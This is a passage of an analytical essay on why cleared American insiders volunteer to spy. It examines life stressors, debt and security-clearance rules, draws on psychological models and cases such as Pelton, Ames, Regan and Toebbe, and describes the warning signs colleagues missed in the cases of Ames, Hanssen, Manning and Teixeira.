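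### Positive events and how long stress lasts

Shaw and Sellers count good events as stressors too, so their stressors include marriages and births as well as divorces and dismissals. Herbig reasons that a welcome change can also unsettle someone for a while, and her figures give this some support. In the six months before the offense, she counts 21 engagements, marriages and new partners, against 19 separations and divorces.

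A new relationship can also matter in ways that have little to do with stress, by bringing expenses, a foreign contact or a person to impress. Nicholson had a promotion, a divorce, sole care of three children and a new girlfriend within about two years, and it is hard to say which mattered. The broader definition also makes the category less useful, because if being promoted and being passed over are both stressors, most employees have had one recently.

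The model's developers have not settled how long a stressor goes on raising the risk. Lenzenweger and Shaw discuss Aldrich Ames, whose father was a severe alcoholic. By his early twenties Ames had been arrested three times, and he had failed out of college before joining the CIA. He then had marital, financial and professional troubles in the years before his espionage. Lenzenweger and Shaw ask which of these an analyst should count, whether a stressor's effect wears off, and if so, what its half-life is. They also wonder whether the effect of some losses, such as the death of a child, ever wears off.

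How quickly a crisis is assumed to fade can change a score a great deal. Nicholson's wife filed for divorce 24 months before his first payment. If the effect of a separation halves every six months, about 6% of it was left by then, compared with half if it halves every two years. Herbig's coders counted an event fully for six months and then not at all, so the separation would have fallen outside their window, and the final order came too late to count.

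Applying a half-life also means treating a stressor as a single event with a date. Nicholson's custody fight lasted two years, with new hearings and new costs, and Dolce's wife was ill for about three. In such cases the pressure may build instead of fading, and an analyst who measures the decay from the filing or the diagnosis would then give it less weight as it got worse.

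## Debt and financial crisis before espionage

Debt is the personal trouble that Herbig's coders recorded most often. A spy may want money, be pushed to act by a debt, or be paid, and many spies fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Debt seems to need less explaining than a divorce or a death in the family because the simple account, in which a man who owes money sells secrets to a foreign government, combines all three.

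### Wanting money, owing it and getting it

In the summary of her report, Herbig writes that money was a motive for 28% of those who began spying in 1990 or later, compared with 41% and 45% in the two earlier groups. These are percentages of all the motives her coders recorded, not of people, and counting people gives different results.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
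| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money as a share of all recorded motives | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| People with money among their motives | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| People whose only or main motive was money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| People who received nothing, where payment is known | 19 of 54 (35%) | 41 of 68 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

The coders found an average of two motives per person in the latest group and about one and a half in the earliest. More motives per person make money a smaller share of all motives, even if just as many people wanted it. The share of people who wanted money fell only from 60% in the earliest group to 55% in the latest. That share has fallen much more since the 1980s, and money is now rarely the only motive. It was the sole motive for 26 people who began in the 1980s but for only seven who began later.

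Across all three groups, 136 people had money among their motives, but only 68 people had recorded trouble with debt, so at least half of those who spied for money had no debt trouble on record. The coders named an immediate financial crisis as the trigger in only 16 cases. Newspapers will have missed some debts, so the true numbers are probably higher, but many people seem to have sold secrets without being pressed for cash. The coders noted 36 people whom others described as greedy or wanting money.

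The 68% who received no payment since 1990 are 34 of the 50 people whose payments are known. If all the other 17 were paid, the figure would be 51%, and if none were, it would be 76%. An unpaid spy may still have wanted money. Of the 94 unpaid people in all three groups, 46 were stopped before they could hand anything over, and 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for payment. *Decade of the Spy*, a US counterintelligence history, describes the Americans who spied in the 1980s as a new breed motivated by money rather than ideology. Herbig's figures support that account of their motive, but most of these people received nothing.

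Most of those who were paid received modest sums. Of the people who began spying since 1990, three are known to have received $100,000 or more, and none has reached $1 million. Only four of the 209 received that much, all of whom began before 1990: John Walker, Aldrich Ames, the CIA translator Larry Wu-tai Chin and the Army sergeant Clyde Conrad. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, also found that among spies with a single motive, three-quarters of the military personnel said they had spied for money, compared with a quarter of the civilians.

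### From the debt to the offer

John Walker had a steady Navy salary when he opened a bar in Ladson, South Carolina. The bar lost money and put him in debt. Late in 1967 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and sold a secret document used to encipher radio messages. He also arranged to be paid $500 to $1,000 a week.

Walker could have closed or sold the bar and paid off what remained from his salary. That would have been slow and meant admitting that the business had failed, but it would not have ruined him. The weekly wage suggests that clearing the debt was not his only aim, because a man who needed a fixed amount would more naturally ask for a lump sum. He also kept spying for well over a decade after the bar could have mattered. He had been arrested for burglary twelve years before he visited the embassy, so he was willing to break the law for money long before he owed any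 on the bar.

Ronald Pelton's debts are the best documented. He had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) since 1965, and by 1979 he earned $24,500 a year as a specialist in Soviet communications. NSA's internal history, *A Spy Like Us*, traces his financial trouble to a failed attempt to build an expensive house for his family in Howard County, Maryland. *Former Official Found Guilty on 4 of Counts in Espionage Trial* (Engelberg, 1986) reports that Pelton blamed thieves who stole the building materials. He filed for bankruptcy in April 1979. *FBI Says Spy Suspect Admits Selling Data* (Schmidt, 1985) reports that he listed debts of $64,650, more than two and a half years' salary, including two mortgages on a house he valued at $31,000. His other assets included $6.80 in cash, $8 in a checking account, four old cars, a bowling ball and a razor.

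Pelton took the usual legal way out of debt, filing for bankruptcy about nine months before he approached the Soviets, although prosecutors told the jury that he had tried to escape bankruptcy by selling secrets, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Agent testifies against accused spy*. The loss of his income seems to have pushed him toward the embassy. He resigned from the NSA about two months after he filed. His obituary in the Press Herald says he feared the consequences at work, because the agency might see an employee in financial trouble as a target for foreign recruiters. He then drifted between jobs, selling cars and boats and trying to work as a computer consultant, and spent about $13,000 of retirement money. On January 14, 1980, with a few hundred dollars in the bank, he telephoned the Soviet embassy. He told the FBI that he had thought about it for no more than a week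 or two.

An FBI agent who questioned Pelton testified that he said people do crazy things "when you're broke and you're desperate and your family can barely survive" (Los Angeles Times, *Questioning of Spy Suspect Recalled*, 1986). Pelton disputed parts of the agents' account at his trial, but the dates and the bank balance support this part.

The obvious alternative for Pelton was to keep his job, and another analyst's case suggests that the NSA might have let him. That analyst held a top secret clearance and filed for bankruptcy three times in 17 years. The agency learned of his troubles in 1984, nine years after his first filing, and told him to "shape up or ship out". He stayed, and soon afterward he got a raise of nearly $2,000. If Pelton misjudged the agency, his fear of being treated as a security risk contributed more to his becoming one than the debt itself did.

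Espionage also did little to fix his finances. He first demanded $400,000, but the Soviets paid him $35,000 over five years, less than a year and a half of his old salary. When the FBI arrested him in November 1985, he was selling yachts and drawing a $600 weekly advance on his commissions, and his only other asset was a 1979 Lincoln worth $1,000.

Aldrich Ames also had debts when he approached the Soviets. He was going through a divorce, and his new partner's spending worried him. On April 16, 1985, he took a letter to the Soviet embassy in Washington asking for $50,000, which he received the next month. He first planned a sort of swindle, in which the Soviets would pay him to name agents he believed they already controlled. He could have borrowed from a credit union, as other CIA employees did, agreed on a repayment plan with his creditors, or spent less. He later told Senate investigators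 that he had overreacted to the pressure.

Ames went beyond his small initial plan in June 1985. After receiving the $50,000, he gave the Soviets the names of most of the people spying for the CIA inside their government. His debt may explain his visit in April, but it cannot explain the June disclosure, because he already had the money he had asked for. Ames said he gave the names because one of those sources might have exposed him. He kept taking money for nearly nine years. In an interview that Herbig quotes, he explained why he had wanted it: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure".

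Brian Regan was an Air Force master sergeant at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs US spy satellites. He was approaching retirement with a family to support and well over $100,000 in debts. He copied thousands of classified pages, buried many of them in parks in Virginia and Maryland, and drafted a letter offering secrets to Saddam Hussein for $13 million. The FBI arrested him in August 2001 as he was about to fly to Zurich, before any foreign government had paid him. A jury convicted him in 2003, and he received a life sentence.

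Regan had a military pension coming and a contractor's job after he retired, so he could have declared bankruptcy and started again on two incomes. He asked for $13 million, about a hundred times what he owed, which is hard to explain by debt alone. He seems to have wanted a different life, and debt was perhaps the most painful part of the one he had. Shaw and Sellers list Ames, Regan and Harold Nicholson among spies whom financial stress motivated "initially, in part".

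Herbig cites a psychiatrist who interviewed Regan and two FBI agents who had spied for Moscow, Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts. All three wanted money, but he concluded that the underlying motive was usually an unbearable fear of failure. If he is right, that would explain why people pass over remedies that look obvious to others. Bankruptcy removes the debt but puts the failure on the public record, and a man who cannot stand to look like a failure may prefer a crime he expects to keep secret. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from interviews with three prisoners after the fact, and Pelton became a spy even after going bankrupt.

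In 2022 Jareh Dalke, who had just left the NSA, offered classified information to a man he believed was a Russian agent and told him that he owed $237,000, of which $93,000 would soon fall due. The man was an FBI employee, who paid him $16,499 in cryptocurrency for excerpts from classified documents. Dalke then asked for $85,000 for the rest. FBI agents arrested him that September, moments after he sent the files, and in April 2024 a judge sentenced him to almost 22 years in prison.

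Unlike Regan's demand, Dalke's price was close to the part of his debt that was about to come due, so it is more plausible that he based it on the debt. He also described the debt during the crime, so he did not make it up afterward for a judge. But he was trying to make a sale, and he may have exaggerated the debt to explain his hurry or to convince a suspicious buyer that he was genuine. He also claimed a family connection to Russia. Nathan Laatsch turned down money, so financial need is not a requirement for volunteering.

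### How the clearance rules treat debt

US agencies use 13 adjudicative guidelines to decide whether to grant a security clearance. The rationale for Guideline F, which covers finances, is that people who live beyond their means or do not pay what they owe may lack self-control or judgment, or may be unwilling to follow rules. Overextended people are also considered more likely to do something illegal to raise money. Wealth that a person's known income cannot explain also counts against them.

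The rule concerns conduct more than the amount owed. An applicant can answer the concern by showing that the trouble came from something largely outside his control, such as a layoff, an illness, a divorce or a predatory loan, and that he acted responsibly afterward. He can also point to financial counseling, a repayment plan he is keeping to, or good reasons for disputing the debt. A Defense Department directive in force in 1986 already reflected this principle. It did not treat bankruptcy in itself as grounds for refusing a clearance, but it let officials consider a recent bankruptcy "with continuing financial problems".

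Finances are the most common ground in the published decisions on appeals by defense contractors' employees. This reflects only how often officials find debt, so it doesn't show how often debt leads to betrayal. Debt is also easier to find than resentment or vanity, because creditors and courts keep records of it.

During Pelton's trial, Washington Post reporters reviewed 2,536 bankruptcy files from the federal court in Baltimore, dating back to 1981. *U.S. Security Workers File for Bankruptcy* (Sinclair and Woodward, 1986) reported that 56 of the files, about 2%, belonged to government employees in intelligence, national security or sensitive military jobs. There was no sign that any of the 56 was a spy.

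Pelton would not have stood out among them. A Navy technician with access to codes owed $6,100, and an analyst who had spent 25 years at the NSA owed $27,000 on a salary of $23,400. An NSA systems analyst who earned nearly $40,000 owed more than $75,000, more than Pelton did. A CIA officer took out a $15,000 third mortgage to pay for an illness in the family, but received less than $6,700 after the lender's $4,500 fee and other deductions. He filed for bankruptcy to challenge the terms and repaid every other creditor in full. He did not think anyone at the CIA knew.

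Most employers didn't know about the debts. Privacy law stopped credit unions from telling the agencies which members had gone bankrupt unless an investigation was already under way. The agencies reviewed people with top secret clearances only every five years, and those reviews were backlogged. Automated record checks have since narrowed that gap.

Debt is weak evidence that a particular person will spy. The credit union that served Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, had about 61,000 members, including current and retired NSA employees, and two or three of them went bankrupt every month. At that rate, three years would produce between 72 and 108 bankruptcies. In 68 years of cases from the whole country, Herbig found 68 Americans who had debt trouble before they spied.

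Not every member worked with secrets, and bankruptcy is a stricter test than the "trouble with debt" that Herbig's coders looked for. A looser test would only add more debtors who never spied. One of the lawyers in the Post's story said for every bankruptcy filing, many other people were in equal or worse trouble. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, 37% of American adults said they would not cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent. That is a mild kind of trouble, but it shows how much the number of people counted as having money problems depends on the definition.

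Debt can therefore be common among spies and still be almost useless for picking them out. A third of the 209 people Herbig studied had debt trouble on record. But even if debtors are several times more likely than other employees to sell secrets, the chance that any one of them will do so is still tiny, and nearly all the debtors an agency finds will be people like the CIA officer with the third mortgage. Herbig and Wiskoff reached the same view of the guidelines as a whole. Some 80% of the 150 spies they studied had shown at least one problem that the guidelines cover, but such problems are so common among cleared people, and espionage so rare, that the problems cannot predict espionage by themselves.

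Guideline F still has a purpose, since an agency may reasonably refuse secrets to people who are careless with money, whether or not they would ever volunteer to spy. But if employees believe they will lose their jobs for admitting a debt, they will hide it, or resign, as Pelton did. One NSA analyst in the Post's files owed $22,474 after her former husband went bankrupt and his creditors pursued her. She had asked a credit union for a loan to combine her debts, and said they laughed at her. She had no plans to tell the agency, because it was "none of their business".

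Officials disagreed over what a bankruptcy meant. One called debtors in sensitive jobs "sitting ducks for the KGB". Others told the Post that they had no evidence of the KGB looking for people in financial trouble, and that it generally waited for people like Pelton to come to it. Another official thought a bankruptcy was probably a good sign, because someone who is selling secrets should not need one. The CIA officer's lawyer also preferred that employees in debt file for bankruptcy, because the court holds off creditors while the employee works out a plan. He thought the greatest risks were people in trouble who got no help. Nearly everything in the Baltimore files fits his view except Pelton's case, and Pelton had also given up his salary.

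### When the debt is a symptom

A debt may also result from an earlier problem. Guideline F allows for this, since it treats financial trouble as a possible sign of heavy gambling, drinking, drug use or mental illness. In that case, the order of events on the critical path changes, because the debt would be a result of the earlier problem rather than a stressor that struck an otherwise steady employee. Paying it off would bring relief only until the same problem led to more debt.

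The NSA analyst with three bankruptcies fits this description fairly well. He told the Post that he came from a poor family, wanted things he could not afford, and lived above his means. He kept overspending after the agency's warning and the raise, and his third filing listed debts of $50,892. He said he would never consider selling secrets to pay his debts, and nothing suggests that he did. So even chronic overspending, which ought to predict espionage better than one bad year does, mostly identifies people who never spy.

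Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, did not volunteer but was recruited by Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for Chinese intelligence. Kuo paid for their trips to Las Vegas and covered Bergersen's gambling there, then began asking for documents. Herbig's coders put money first among Bergersen's motives, but he denied that and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. The two explanations are compatible, because a gambler needs money and whoever pays for his gambling gains leverage over him, but they call for different remedies. A loan would not have helped Bergersen much, while treatment for the gambling might have.

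Pelton drank heavily and used drugs, but the NSA history places this after he had begun spying, left his family and moved in with a girlfriend. The Los Angeles Times dates the separation from his wife to April 1985, more than five years after his first call to the embassy. Drinking and drugs therefore do not seem to explain his earlier debts, which came from a house he could not afford to finish, and possibly from bad luck.

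One way to tell a passing crisis from a lasting weakness is to see whether the trouble comes back once the debt is gone. Ames had his $50,000 within a month and wanted more. A researcher whom Herbig cites, who interviewed convicted spies, describes a type who has a pressing need for money and can neither wait nor plan a legal way to get it. He writes that espionage can solve such a person's problem almost at once, but only temporarily. Several years of accounts might reveal this weakness, though a single unpaid bill would not.

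A spy's finances may also improve once the payments start, and an employer who watches only for debt would see only the improvement. In early 1983, after a trip to Vienna on which the KGB paid him $15,000, Pelton opened a new bank account and made two cash deposits of $5,000. Herbig's coders noted unexplained wealth during the espionage in 44 of the 209 cases. The senior official who saw bankruptcy as a good sign said he would rather know about anyone who suddenly had large sums of money.

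## How a person in crisis comes to make an offer

Most of the indebted volunteers, including Regan and Ames, had a lawful way out. The critical-path model covers the pressure on such a man and the conduct his colleagues can see, but it leaves out his decision to sell secrets rather than ask for help, resign or wait. Two clinicians who studied captured spies have tried to explain that decision, but they disagree about what sort of person makes it.

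### Personality, crisis and opportunity

In *Why Spy Now?* (2017), the CIA psychologist Ursula Wilder updated a model from her classified 2003 article "Why Spy?". She argues that a person needs a dysfunctional personality, a state of crisis and an easy opportunity to become a spy. Opportunity means access to secrets and a customer who seems safe to deal with. Strength in any of these areas lowers the risk. She limits the model to people who spy mainly for themselves, which excludes the few who act from conscience, and warns that it won't fit some self-interested spies either.

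Wilder describes three main personality types. Psychopaths enjoy deceiving people and plan badly for the long term. Narcissists have an inflated view of themselves and turn vengeful when anyone contradicts it. Immature adults act on daydreams and are often shocked by the consequences. Many people have some of these traits and never do anything wrong. In her view, spies differ because they have few good qualities, such as empathy, patience or the ability to take criticism, to balance the bad ones.

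The crisis has to be so urgent that the person loses perspective and thinks only of ending it. It may be a divorce or bankruptcy that everyone knows about, or it may be rage over a slight or humiliation at being outperformed, which colleagues never notice. Wilder's main example is Harold Nicholson, who lived a solid middle-class life but felt deeply humiliated that he had no savings and could not give his children more. If she is right, his divorce mattered less than a private feeling that can't be dated.

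Invisible crises make the model hard to test. Herbig's counts of divorces and deaths cannot include them. Nathan Laatsch had no known personal crisis, but he might have had a hidden one, so his case cannot count against Wilder. CIA employees seem to think that private grievances matter. After Ames's arrest, the agency surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees, who ranked emotional instability linked to ambition, anger, lack of recognition and loneliness as the greatest vulnerability. Drug abuse and illicit sex came second, and crises brought on by debt, work or depression came third. These rankings are only opinion, but they come from people who knew the workplace.

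The three elements also reinforce one another. People with these personalities lose more jobs and relationships than most, and each loss strengthens their worst traits when they most need to be steady. William Kampiles, for example, joined the CIA in 1977 at the age of 22, after it had rejected him for training as a case officer, who recruits and runs agents. He took a job in its operations center instead. He despised the work, clashed with his supervisor and kept asking for a transfer until the agency formally told him he had to stay for two years. He then smuggled out a top secret satellite manual, hoping its disappearance would get his supervisor into trouble.

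Kampiles resigned under pressure. Four months later, while visiting relatives in Athens, he sold the manual to the Soviets for $3,000. He had a vague idea that this would prove to the CIA that he could work as a double agent, and he told a former colleague about his Soviet contacts, which led to his arrest. His fantasies about the job led to the crisis and then made this plan seem sensible to him, when almost anyone else would have looked for other work.

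### An intolerable sense of failure

David Charney is the psychiatrist whom Herbig cites on Regan, Hanssen and Pitts. His *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010) is based mainly on these three spies, whose defense teams he advised. He could visit each for up to two hours a week over a year, or about 100 hours at most. He also studied most of the other known American cases from public sources.

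Charney concluded that the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". Because the definition is private, a missed promotion that a supervisor regards as a minor setback may devastate the person who missed it. In CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy*, he said that other people who feel like failures drink too much, have affairs or quit their jobs. A few work in intelligence, where they can respond to the same feeling by spying.

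One model divides a spy's life into ten stages, three of which come before the offer. In the sensitizing stage, an experience such as a harsh childhood or a trauma leaves the person more open to committing betrayal, though most people with similar histories never spy. In the stress stage, ordinary setbacks pile up until life seems out of control. In the crisis stage, an option the person had never considered, or had ruled out, begins to look like a reasonable or even brilliant solution. Irvin (2016), in *NOIR*, compares this state of mind to panic.

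At first the new spy feels relieved, clever and in control, and his money troubles may seem to be over. Once the crisis has passed, he realizes that he cannot undo what he did, a stage Charney calls the morning after. Confessing would mean prison, and his handler is unlikely to let him go. During the long active stage he worries that a defector will expose him, and he may go through dormant periods in which he produces little and hopes his handler will forget him. The last three stages are the time before arrest, the arrest itself, and years of brooding in prison. Charney thinks a spy who regrets his decision would come forward if he had a safe way to do so.

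*The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) also summarizes Project Slammer, whose findings only partly fit this sequence. The Slammer researchers also found that the early excitement fades and that spies feel too afraid of punishment to stop. But they reported that spies show no remorse until after their arrest, whereas Charney puts remorse soon after the offer. They may mean different things by remorse. A spy can bitterly regret being trapped without feeling sorry for what he did, and much of what Charney describes is regret of that kind.

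Charney and Wilder disagree more deeply about personality. Wilder considers a serious personality flaw essential, whereas Irvin presents Charney's spies as mostly normal, trustworthy people who made very poor choices under particular circumstances. Their disagreement resembles the difference between the interactive and additive versions of the diathesis-stress model. Screening at hiring could find at least some future spies if Wilder is right, but it would miss most of them if Charney is.

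Hanssen is one of the three men on whom Charney's theory mainly rests, but it is hard to call him essentially normal. A psychological evaluation for the government's damage assessment found that he had a mix of psychopathic, narcissistic and dependent features. According to Wilder, he also secretly filmed himself having sex with his wife so that a friend could watch.

The interviews are also imperfect evidence. Charney told Pitts that he could partly redeem himself by talking openly about his motives, and a prisoner with that incentive might prefer a story about failure to one about greed, since it is more sympathetic and sounds like insight. Charney believes the men were less guarded because he was working for the defense, though, and he may be right. The theory is also hard to disprove, because nearly everyone has failed at something, and if only the spy can say what counted as failure,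 no outside evidence can show that he did not feel he had failed.

### Why other options drop out

In both accounts, the crisis changes which choices a person can see. Wilder describes how a sense of threat and a loss of control leave a person feeling helpless and desperate to fight or escape. He then develops what she calls "tunnel vision", in which his attention fixes on the present and he stops thinking about what will happen in a year or ten years. A person who is being humiliated now may therefore not consider that he could later go to prison.

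Jeffrey Carney, a 19-year-old US Air Force linguist in West Berlin, decided over a single night in 1983 to cross to East Germany. He had helped pay for his parents' divorce, but had just been home on leave and found his father living in the house again. The Air Force had withdrawn his certification as a language instructor, and he blamed his supervisors. That night he asked several friends and acquaintances to go out with him, but they all refused, so he went to some bars alone and thought about suicide. In one of them he read an article about a Taiwanese pilot who had defected to China and received money and a parade. He took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie and walked across.

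Carney wanted to defect, but the East Germans talked him into returning to his post and spying for them there. He still counts as a volunteer because he made the first approach. A volunteer's plan may therefore be quite vague when he makes contact, with the foreign intelligence service supplying the rest.

Carney was right that some of his other options were closed. He was coming to terms with being gay, which could have ended a military career at the time, so he had good reason not to confide in the Air Force. Ronald Pelton feared what the NSA would do if it learned of his bankruptcy. Telling such people to ask for help is useful only if asking is safe. Resigning does not always solve the problem either, since Kampiles and Pelton both volunteered after they had left, when they had lost their income or standing but still had secrets to sell.

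Narrowed attention explains why a person acts rashly, but not why he thinks of espionage. Herbig calls the forming of that idea conception, and in several cases it seems to have come from an example close at hand. Carney had the article about the pilot. Nicholson began a few months after Ames's arrest. Wilder says the arrest prompted him, because he noticed how long and profitably Ames had spied and thought he could do it better. Hanssen got the idea from FBI files on Soviet agents, whose methods struck him as amateurish. His family was also so short of money in New York at the time that his wife once raided the children's piggy banks. Wilder gives both explanations, and they are compatible, since the lack of money gave Hanssen a reason to spy and the files showed him how.

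If examples matter this much, publicity about a captured spy may deter most readers and instruct a few.

### Telling oneself it is all right

A person who sees espionage as a solution still has to overcome his own objections. Project Slammer's subjects saw themselves as special and deserving, and not as bad people. They thought they had no other option, or no easier one, that they were only doing what others often did, and that nobody was really being hurt. Charney and Irvin add that the justification continues after the first offer, as the spy grows contemptuous of the security system that fails to catch him.

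An insider with a grievance sees the employer as the wrongdoer. Carney said that each time he took information out, he felt he was slapping his supervisors in the face. Disgruntled spies often separate the agency they resent from the country they betray. Charney found that they still thought of themselves as patriots and said they had never meant to harm the country. Spying is easier to excuse when the target seems to be only a supervisor or an agency, even though the damage reaches much further.

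The argument that everyone does it relies on comparison. Frank Terpil, a former CIA communications officer who sold weapons and classified information, compared himself with chemical workers who made napalm and didn't dwell on its use. Hanssen said that in the march of history "a little espionage doesn't amount to a hill of beans". Neither man denied what he had done, but each chose a comparison that made it look small.

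Loyalty to family lets a person see the crime as a duty. In a letter from prison, Nicholson wrote that patriotism, loyalty and honor "all took a back seat" when his children and his future were threatened. This excuse could have persuaded him even if it was inaccurate.

Most of these statements come from after the arrest, so Nicholson's journal is better evidence. In July 1985, nine years before he volunteered and while he was still married, he wrote that he was extremely tired of American society, values, law and hypocrisy. The entry suggests that some of his detachment from his country predated the divorce, the shortage of money and the arrest of Ames. It doesn't show that he was planning anything, and plenty of loyal people have written something similar.

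### What the internet changes

Wilder argues that the internet has affected all three elements, and opportunity most of all. People with a weakness for gambling, spending or sex can indulge it at any hour, which creates new crises. A person with a grudge can find strangers who share it and encourage him, or an intelligence officer who pretends to share it. Someone who spends time among the worst content online may come to think that passing on a few documents is trivial by comparison, much as Hanssen thought his spying was trivial compared with the rest of history. Actions on a screen can also seem unreal, which is especially dangerous for people who already confuse fantasy with fact.

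She offers little direct evidence for this. The surveys she cites found high levels of narcissism, psychopathy and sadism among online trolls, but they did not study spies. She also acknowledges that someone in trouble may meet people online who ease his loneliness and steer him toward something better. Nobody seems to have counted how often each happens among people with access to secrets.

Her point about customers applies more clearly to leakers, because many news organizations now run systems that let sources send documents anonymously. Foreign intelligence services seldom work for long without knowing a source's identity, both for safety and to check that he is genuine. Herbig found that between 1990 and 2015 volunteers still most often began by contacting an embassy. The internet also makes it easier to meet a false customer, as Laatsch did when an FBI agent answered his email.

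### Jonathan Toebbe

Jonathan Toebbe was a nuclear engineer who worked on the US Navy's submarine reactors. According to an FBI affidavit, in April 2020 he mailed a foreign government a parcel containing a sample of restricted nuclear information and instructions for contacting him secretly. The FBI obtained the parcel that December and wrote back, posing as that government. In June 2021 he left a memory card hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich at a site in West Virginia while his wife, Diana, kept watch. The FBI paid him $100,000 in cryptocurrency over several months and arrested the couple in October. Both pleaded guilty, and in November 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison and her to more than 21.

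At his sentencing, Toebbe said he had been under stress at work, drinking heavily and going through what he took to be a breakdown. He said he had believed that his family was in danger and that American democracy was about to collapse. This closely matches the sense of threat and urge to escape that Wilder describes. But he was speaking to a judge who was about to sentence him, and because he had pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which prosecutors could have tested his account.

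What he wrote during the crime suggests a slower process. He told the supposed foreign officials that he had collected the files over several years, smuggling out a few pages at a time to avoid suspicion. He may have been exaggerating to reassure a buyer. Messages that prosecutors presented after his arrest also point to an earlier start, although their meaning is disputed. In March 2019 he told his wife that something they had talked themselves into was not morally defensible, and she replied that she had no problem with it and felt no loyalty to abstractions. Her lawyer argued that the couple had wanted to emigrate because they disliked then-President Donald Trump.

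Wilder's model fits Toebbe better than Charney's does. He had access, he chose a customer he thought was safe, and he at least claimed to have had a crisis that colleagues might not have noticed. Some of his emails also show the kind of fantasy she associates with immaturity. In one he imagined running into his contact in a café some day and laughing over a bottle of wine about their exploits. But a few sentences are no basis for a diagnosis, and her model fits more easily because it accepts almost any kind of crisis. Charney's requires a sense of personal failure, and Toebbe spoke of danger to his family, not of failure. Someone could reply that he felt he had failed to protect them, but that kind of reply could make the theory fit any case.

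The internet played a smaller part in Toebbe's case than Wilder's argument suggests. Toebbe found his customer by post, then hid his identity with encrypted email and cryptocurrency until the FBI persuaded him to leave the memory cards in person at places where agents could watch him.

Neither account explains how someone in a panic could spend years collecting documents a few pages at a time. If Toebbe was telling the truth about that, the crisis may have determined when he mailed the parcel, but he had been preparing for much longer. Both accounts also describe one person whose view of his options narrows, but two people were involved here, and a spouse is often the person most likely to notice a bad plan and object to it. Jonathan Toebbe apparently did voice a doubt in 2019, though it is unclear what the couple were discussing, and his wife did not share it.

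## Warning signs missed and responses that raised the risk

A spouse may know of a plan to spy, and colleagues often see signs of strain in the person planning it. After a serious betrayal, governments usually order a review of what colleagues noticed and how they responded. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both volunteered to Moscow. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave classified records to WikiLeaks. Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified intelligence in a chat group on Discord. No foreign service recruited any of the four, and in each case someone had noticed trouble long before the arrest.

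| Insider | What others noticed | Who knew, and when | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | Drinking on the job; missing reports on his Soviet contacts; sudden wealth | Supervisors during the 1980s; a colleague reported the wealth in November 1989 | The investigator left for a training course and nobody took over |
| Robert Hanssen | Unexplained cash; breaking into a superior's computer; password-cracking software | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, in 1990; FBI staff in 1993 and 1997 | A supervisor did not pursue the report about cash; others accepted Hanssen's explanations |
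| Chelsea Manning | Psychological problems; a violent reaction to counseling | Supervisors and mental health staff, from basic training to 2010 | The Army deployed her anyway, and later took her weapon but not her access |
| Jack Teixeira | Repeatedly reading intelligence his job did not require | Coworkers and a supervisor from July or August 2022; squadron leaders by early 2023 | Three people withheld what they knew from security officials |

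Most of these warnings came after the damage had begun. Ames gave the Soviets the names of the CIA's sources in June 1985, so a perfect inquiry in 1989 could have ended his spying four years sooner but not undone that betrayal. Hanssen had first sold secrets in 1979. The FBI believes that Teixeira began posting classified material in February 2022, about five months before anyone at work is known to have noticed his reading. In these three cases, the best-documented behavior offered a chance to catch the insider but came too late to prevent the first betrayal.

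Manning is a partial exception. Her violent reaction to a counseling session came in December 2009, weeks before she first sent records to WikiLeaks, and some warnings were much older. According to Shaw and Sellers, the Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. But her demotion came in May 2010, after she had sent most of the records.

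### Where the warnings stopped

Information about Ames was spread across separate offices. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that the CIA's Counterintelligence Center learned he had bought a house for $540,000 without a mortgage. In December 1990 the center asked the Office of Security to look into his finances. But the examiners who gave him a polygraph the following April did not know about the money, and he passed.

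Teixeira's unit also did not know that investigators had found some negative information during his background check. Officials weighed that information before granting him a top secret clearance in June 2021, but they did not routinely pass such details to the unit. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) suggests that the unit might have acted faster if it had known. That is possible, but his supervisors already knew of four incidents and did little about them.

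Privacy rules account for some of the separation, and they protect innocent people. Shaw and Sellers give the example of Aaron Alexis, a contractor who shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. Police records documented his psychiatric problems and his risk of violence, but he had no convictions, and neither his employer nor the office that handled his clearance obtained the records. Shaw and Sellers think access to them would probably have prevented the attack. But an employer who could read every such record would also see unproven accusations against many people who will never hurt anyone, and some of them would lose their jobs.

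Some managers knew about a problem and passed it on. Ames drank heavily during a posting in Mexico City in the early 1980s. His supervisor there recommended that he get counseling when he returned to headquarters, but he had only one conversation. The CIA then put him in charge of a counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994) described him as frequently drunk on the job during his years of espionage. Each new manager could treat the drinking as new and fairly minor.

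Teixeira's supervisors handled the problem themselves instead. A coworker first saw him viewing intelligence on top secret websites in July or August 2022 and told his supervisor, who made no written record. On September 15 another member of the unit saw him copying something onto a sticky note. Teixeira was told to shred the note, and the supervisor recorded the incident in a memo and ordered him to stop researching matters he had no need to know. On October 25 he asked detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer some himself, apparently from top secret material. His superiors again ordered him to stop and wrote a second memo.

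After a coworker caught Teixeira again on January 30, 2023, the squadron's leaders discussed the matter and gave security officials what the inspector general calls a "substantially minimized version", without handing over the memos. By then Teixeira had gone from typing out passages, which he had done for months, to photographing whole documents at home. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

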